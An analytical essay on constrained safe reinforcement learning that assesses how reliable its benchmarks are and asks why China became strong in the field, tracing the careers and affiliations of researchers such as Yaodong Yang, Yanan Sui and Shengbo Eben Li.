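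The number of runs matters as well. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on eight tasks and calculated how uncertain the final score would have been with fewer runs. The margin of error averaged about 90% of the score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, then fell slowly. In two tasks, three runs gave a narrower margin than 20 because the first few happened to agree. Safety Gym's original results and CUP's results on that benchmark both used three runs per task, so small differences in either are weak evidence.

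The tests are also much simpler than the hazards a real robot faces. Xie points out that a real robot has to monitor its motor temperature, frame stress and joint speed, while the benchmarks usually check one cost against one threshold. Most of the simulated robots also receive a list of distances to nearby objects. When Tomilin and colleagues gave their agents camera images instead, no method learned anything useful in five of the eight tasks, not even plain PPO. In the other three, the agents earned less reward and had more trouble keeping to the limit.

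### Others can check the results

The best defence of benchmark papers is that other people can test their claims. The original CUP paper presented its method as better than PPO-Lagrangian at respecting limits. The Luxembourg researchers ran CUP with Peking University's own software and found that its cost exceeded the limit of 25 in at least two tasks. In one of them, where a simple robot must press buttons, CUP had a cost of 30.1 and a return of 3.56, while PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 24.1 and a return of 9.05. Without common tasks and public code, readers would have had little besides the original table to judge CUP by.

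*CRAX* is a broader re-evaluation, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 24 contests in total. In the table, a method wins a contest if it has the highest reward among methods whose safety cost is below 25.

| Method | Contests won | Contests with cost below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| Plain PPO | 2 | 12% |
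| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with costs subtracted from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO with the *Saute RL* method | 1 | 25% |

P3O, from Tsinghua, won most often but exceeded the cost limit in more than a quarter of the contests. PPO-Lagrangian almost always stayed within the limit but rarely earned the highest reward. An engineer who needs reliability would choose PPO-Lagrangian, while one who can test each trained agent before using it might prefer P3O. Plain PPO ignores cost but still kept it below 25 in the two contests it won, which shows that some contests hardly test safety.

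Other tasks can favour other methods. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests constrained RL on planning problems that companies face. There, P3O could perform differently after training than during it, especially where a small change in behaviour breaks a constraint. FOCOPS and CPO satisfied the constraints more reliably than Lagrangian methods that reuse old experience. So P3O's first place in *CRAX* holds for simulated robots but may not carry over to a warehouse or a power grid.

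### Cheap for everyone

Low cost and easy publication are weak explanations for why constrained safe reinforcement learning became a strength in China, because they apply elsewhere too. American academics typically have about four GPUs and also need conference papers. Researchers in Luxembourg publish the same kind of paper, and the low cost of small simulations also attracted researchers in Eindhoven. Chinese universities may press their students harder to publish at ranked conferences, which would partly support the explanation, but nobody seems to have measured the difference among AI researchers.

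The explanation also fits badly with China's best work in this field. The Peking University group built OmniSafe and Safety Gymnasium, which made it easier for everyone else to change a multiplier rule, run the standard tasks and publish the results. A group that wanted many papers for little effort would have written those papers itself. In the foundation-model study by Hao and colleagues, only 1.5% of papers were about such tools, so building them is not the usual route to publication. The group did benefit from its software, which let it run new experiments more quickly and is cited by other researchers.

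The publication argument better explains the choice of subject. Constrained RL gives every method two numbers, while interpretability researchers have no such simple score for whether they have understood a network. This fits Toner and Acharya's finding that China is further behind in interpretability than in robustness, where researchers can count how often altered images fool a classifier. Still, a student with one GPU could just as well have chosen robustness, or ordinary RL from recorded data. The argument therefore explains why Chinese researchers might prefer subjects with clear scores, but not why they chose constrained RL.

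Chinese researchers were familiar with ranked conferences and publication requirements well before 2020, so these can't explain the timing on their own. The release of Safety Gym in 2019 fits the timing better, since a group that began work soon afterwards could have published by 2021 or 2022. But researchers in every other country could start using it at the same time, so its release alone doesn't explain why the field became a strength in China.

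## Did researchers trained abroad bring it to China?

China may have become strong in constrained RL because a few people learned about it abroad, took posts at Chinese universities and trained students there. This would fit the way the best-known work clusters in a few groups, since an expert works in only one or two places, whereas anyone could download Safety Gym in 2019. The careers of four prominent researchers only partly support this explanation. Two had published on constraints before they moved to China, one took up the subject years after his return, and the evidence on the fourth is unclear.

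### Yaodong Yang and the students from Zhejiang

Yaodong Yang co-wrote most of the Peking University group's best-known papers. According to his Peking University staff page, *Yaodong Yang*, he took his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, a master's at Imperial College London and a doctorate at University College London, then became an assistant professor at King's College London. He was also a principal researcher at Huawei UK, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*.

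Neither page gives the date of his return, but his papers narrow the range. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (MACPO) lists him at King's in October 2021. The review by Gu and colleagues, which first appeared in May 2022, lists him at Peking. So he was working on constraints before he left London.

Constraints were probably a side interest at that point. His Peking University staff page, which dates from 2022 or later because it mentions a prize from that year, lists his research areas as RL, game theory and multi-agent systems, but not safety. In December 2023, the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yaodong Yang* (2023) listed AI alignment among his fields and described a laboratory working partly on value alignment. He brought his interest in constraints with him, but it seems to have become central to his work only in Beijing.

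Some of Yaodong Yang's most important collaborators had also started this work without him. The first version of *CUP*, from February 2022, does not list him as an author. Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai, who later helped build OmniSafe, were then at Zhejiang University. The lead author, Long Yang, had posts at Zhejiang and Peking. The other authors were at Zhejiang, Tsinghua and the games company NetEase, and none gave an address outside China. Yaodong Yang became an author in the later version by Yang and colleagues.

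The Peking group therefore seems to combine work begun in London with work begun at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. Researchers in both places were already sharing software. The MACPO team built a set of test tasks for several agents, the Zhejiang team published its code, and Gu and colleagues released a collection of existing algorithms with their review. This earlier sharing may explain the group's later interest in software libraries better than any grant condition does.

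### Three careers at Tsinghua

Yanan Sui is the clearest example of a researcher who trained abroad and brought the subject to China. According to Tsinghua University's staff page, he earned his first degree at Tsinghua in 2010, then a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and held postdoctoral posts at Caltech and Stanford. He co-wrote a paper on safe exploration in constrained MDPs in 2018 and returned to Tsinghua as an assistant professor in 2019.

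Sui came to constraints through medicine. His doctoral thesis, listed in Caltech's *Sui, Yanan*, was about electrical stimulation of the spinal cord to help people stand. A doctor looking for the best stimulator setting can't try settings at random, because some may do harm. In 2015, Sui and his co-authors published a method for this kind of search, known as safe Bayesian optimisation. The method starts from a setting known to be safe, estimates how well others would work, and tries only those that should be acceptable even on a pessimistic estimate.

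Suppose a setting is safe if it scores at least 5, and moving the dial by one unit changes the score by at most 1.5. If setting 3 scores 8, every setting from 1 to 5 must be safe. If the doctor then tries setting 5 and it scores 9, setting 7 must also be safe, since its score can't be below 6. The range of settings known to be safe grows with each test, and the doctor never has to try a dangerous one. In a constrained MDP, the agent must also pass only through safe states on its way to a new state.

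Sui kept working on the subject after his return. He published another paper on constrained MDPs in 2020, and dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues among his papers. But he doesn't seem to have founded a large school of constrained RL. Only one of the ten papers from 2020 and 2021 on his staff page is about it, while four concern Parkinson's disease or brain stimulation. *Yanan Sui*, a profile from Hungary's research network HUN-REN, describes his current work as safe RL and robotics for treating neurological patients.

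Shengbo Eben Li can't have brought deep constrained RL home from Michigan, because it hardly existed when he was there. According to Tsinghua University, he spent 2007 at Stanford on a joint doctoral programme and 2009 to 2011 at Michigan as a postdoctoral researcher. He joined Tsinghua's staff in 2012 and visited Berkeley in 2015. His group's early chance-constrained method dates from 2020, eight years after he joined Tsinghua and three years after CPO. Berkeley researchers were combining reachability with learning by 2014, so he may have learned of that idea during his visit, but he already had enough training in control to find it himself.

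Jianyu Chen studied at Berkeley and now leads a research group at Tsinghua. He moved there some time after October 2018 and was publishing on constrained RL with Li by 2021. Li's staff page lists six papers on safe or constrained RL that he and Chen wrote together, including those on SPIL and reachability-constrained RL. Chen's arrival may have helped turn a group of vehicle engineers towards the subject, or he may have taken it up because Li was already working on it.

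| Researcher | Time abroad | Began work in China | Earliest known constrained RL paper | Where he took up the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaodong Yang | London | Late 2021 or early 2022 | 2021 | London |
| Yanan Sui | Caltech, Stanford | 2019 | 2018 | United States |
| Jianyu Chen | Berkeley | After October 2018 | 2021 or earlier | Unclear |
| Shengbo Eben Li | Stanford, Michigan, Berkeley | 2012 | 2020 | China |

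### Students who left

Researchers trained in China have also gone abroad. Qisong Yang has a master's degree from Xidian University in Xi'an and wrote his doctoral thesis on constrained RL at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. In *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Yang objected to limits on average cost because they ignore how bad the worst outcomes are.

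His algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, instead limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. Suppose the delivery robot's limit of 2 applies to the average cost of its worst third of trips. The ordinary limit allows it to go fast on one trip in three, but then the worst third are all fast trips, which cost 4 each. To meet the new limit, it can go fast on only one trip in nine, and its average reward falls from 7.33 to 6.44.

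The algorithm has to estimate the whole spread of possible costs. Yang tried assuming a bell curve, which is simple but can underestimate the danger, and learning the shape of the distribution from data, which makes the agent more cautious. In his tests, both controlled risk better than methods based on the average cost.

The thesis also deals with accidents during training. An agent first practises in a laboratory, where mistakes are tolerable, and learns to explore widely but cautiously before it has a task. Once it has a real task, this exploration policy guides a new policy and gradually gives up control as the new one improves.

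A count by affiliation would credit the thesis to the Netherlands, although Xidian University partly supported the research. The United States also gains from such moves. Changliu Liu, whose Carnegie Mellon group developed SCPO, earned her first degree at Tsinghua and her doctorate at Berkeley. She has stayed at Carnegie Mellon, and her group has papers on the safety of humanoid robots at two 2026 conferences, according to the university's page for Yifan Sun, a doctoral student there. Another Carnegie Mellon robotics researcher, who works on learning and control with formal safety guarantees, earned a degree from Tsinghua in 2017 and a doctorate from Caltech in 2022.

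Liu has kept ties to China and co-wrote two of the six papers by Li and Chen, so some of the "Chinese" research in constrained RL also has an American affiliation.

### Whose paper is it?

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) shows how hard it can be to assign a nationality to research. Six of its seven authors worked at Huawei's British research arm, and the seventh, Jun Wang, was at UCL.

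Their idea is to let the agent see how much of its safety budget is left. The budget z starts at the cost limit d. After each step, the algorithm updates it:

new z = (old z − cost of the step) / γ_cost

Here γ_cost is the discount factor for cost. The agent receives z along with its usual observations. It gets the ordinary reward while z is zero or more, and a large fixed penalty at every step once z is negative.

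Suppose the delivery robot makes four trips a day, with a total cost limit of 8 and no discounting. A fast trip costs 4 and a slow one costs 1, so the limit allows only one fast trip a day. If a policy doesn't take the remaining budget as an input, it can't adjust to whether the robot has already made its fast trip. If it picks a fast trip with probability 1/3 each time, the average daily cost is 8, but the robot exceeds the limit on 41% of days. A policy that takes the remaining budget as an input can make one fast trip and then go slowly. It never exceeds the limit, and its daily reward is 28, compared with an average of 29.33 for the random policy.

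Because the budget is part of the state, almost any ordinary RL algorithm can learn such a policy without a multiplier. One policy can also learn to handle many limits, since changing the limit only changes the starting value of z. In theory, the penalty for exceeding the budget has to be infinite, but Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one, so the agent solves the strict problem only approximately.

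Even if Huawei's British laboratory counts as Chinese, the paper is weak evidence about Chinese academia, because Huawei is a company and the only author who worked mainly at a university was in London.

MACPO is nearly as hard to assign to one location. Its lead author, Shangding Gu, was in Munich, and his co-authors were in Munich, Oxford, London and Shanghai. No author listed a Peking University affiliation on the first version. The paper now looks like part of the Peking University group's work mainly because Yaodong Yang moved there soon afterwards.

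Gu also led the review from Munich, with co-authors in Beijing, London and Shanghai. One of them was Long Yang of the CUP paper, so the review brought together researchers from the London and Hangzhou work. A count by country would not show how they came to work together. They organised the field around five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much data it takes, where to use it, how to test it and what problems remain.

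A paper's apparent nationality can change with the date of the copy. In *DESTA*, Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2021) proposed a safety agent that can overrule another agent's actions, much like the recovery policy in Recovery RL. Each intervention carries a penalty, so the safety agent steps in only when the expected reduction in harm is larger than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, it would overrule an action if doing so cut expected future harm from 0.8 to 0.1, but not if the harm fell only from 0.4 to 0.1.

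*DESTA* first appeared in October 2021, the same month as MACPO, when Yaodong Yang was still listed at King's. A March 2023 revision lists him at Peking University, so a database that used the revision would count China among the paper's countries. Two other authors were at Tsinghua and Zhejiang Normal universities, and most of the rest were at Huawei UK or UCL.

Jun Wang of UCL co-wrote *Sauté RL*, and he and Yaodong Yang both co-wrote MACPO, the review and *DESTA*. London was evidently a centre of safe RL with many links to China. Yang's move strengthened the Chinese side of an existing network.

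### How many researchers return?

Yi Wu, who works on RL at Tsinghua, was the first of four young academics nicknamed the "Berkeley Four" to return to China. The others are Jianyu Chen, Yang Gao and Huazhe Xu. In the KrASIA interview *What will define AI?*, Wu said he returned because he saw great opportunity in China and felt that Chinese professionals faced a ceiling in the United States. He joined Tsinghua in October 2018 and urged his Berkeley classmates to follow.

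All four now lead groups at Tsinghua. A report by the university's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences credits its machine-learning research to eight groups, including these four. Of the four, however, only Chen is an author of Tsinghua's best-known constrained RL papers. Wu was mentored at Berkeley by Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, but returned for reasons unrelated to constraints and went on to work on general RL and the software for training it.

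Figures for AI research as a whole suggest that researchers who stayed in China matter more to the field's growth there than those who returned. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference. Between 2019 and 2022, the share with a first degree from a Chinese university rose from 29% to 47%, and the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. The share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%.

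Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, so at most 13 can have moved to China. This makes it unlikely that a general wave of returning researchers explains China's output in safe reinforcement learning. But the figures cover AI as a whole, and a few returning researchers could still have had a large effect on such a small subject.

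### Could a few founders look like a national pattern?

A few appointments can make a country look specialised by chance. If 20 researchers return and each is equally likely to work on any of ten subjects, each subject will get two on average, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one will get five or more. If those researchers then trained students, the country would seem to have a special talent for that subject, and an observer might look for a national cause that didn't exist.

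A few chance appointments could explain why China seems stronger in constraints than in interpretability. Yaodong Yang and Sui already had papers on constraints when they were appointed, so they brought that subject with them. Their appointments are more directly linked to the topic than grants for robots or pressure to publish. This explanation would be more convincing if returning researchers were more common in constrained RL than in other Chinese RL research, but nobody seems to have made that comparison.

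The timing fits some groups better than others. Sui's return in 2019 and Chen's move after October 2018 came early enough to influence work in 2020 and 2021. Yaodong Yang arrived too late to have started the research behind the first CUP paper, but just in time for OmniSafe, Safety Gymnasium and *Safe RLHF* in 2023.

It is harder to say why this happened in China and not elsewhere, because India and many European countries also hire people who trained in the United States. Chinese universities may have had more new posts to offer, or more students for each new professor to recruit. Tsinghua attracted all four of the Berkeley researchers, which is weak evidence for this, but the careers alone can't show that China had an advantage.

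If Yaodong Yang had stayed in London, the Peking group would probably not have produced the same libraries or applied constraints to chatbots so soon. Ji and Dai might still have built software at Zhejiang, where they had already helped publish the code for CUP. His absence would have had little effect on Li's group at Tsinghua or the power-station researchers behind CPQ. P3O would probably have appeared too, although its first author, Linrui Zhang, also worked on the first CUP paper, so it was not a fully independent effort.
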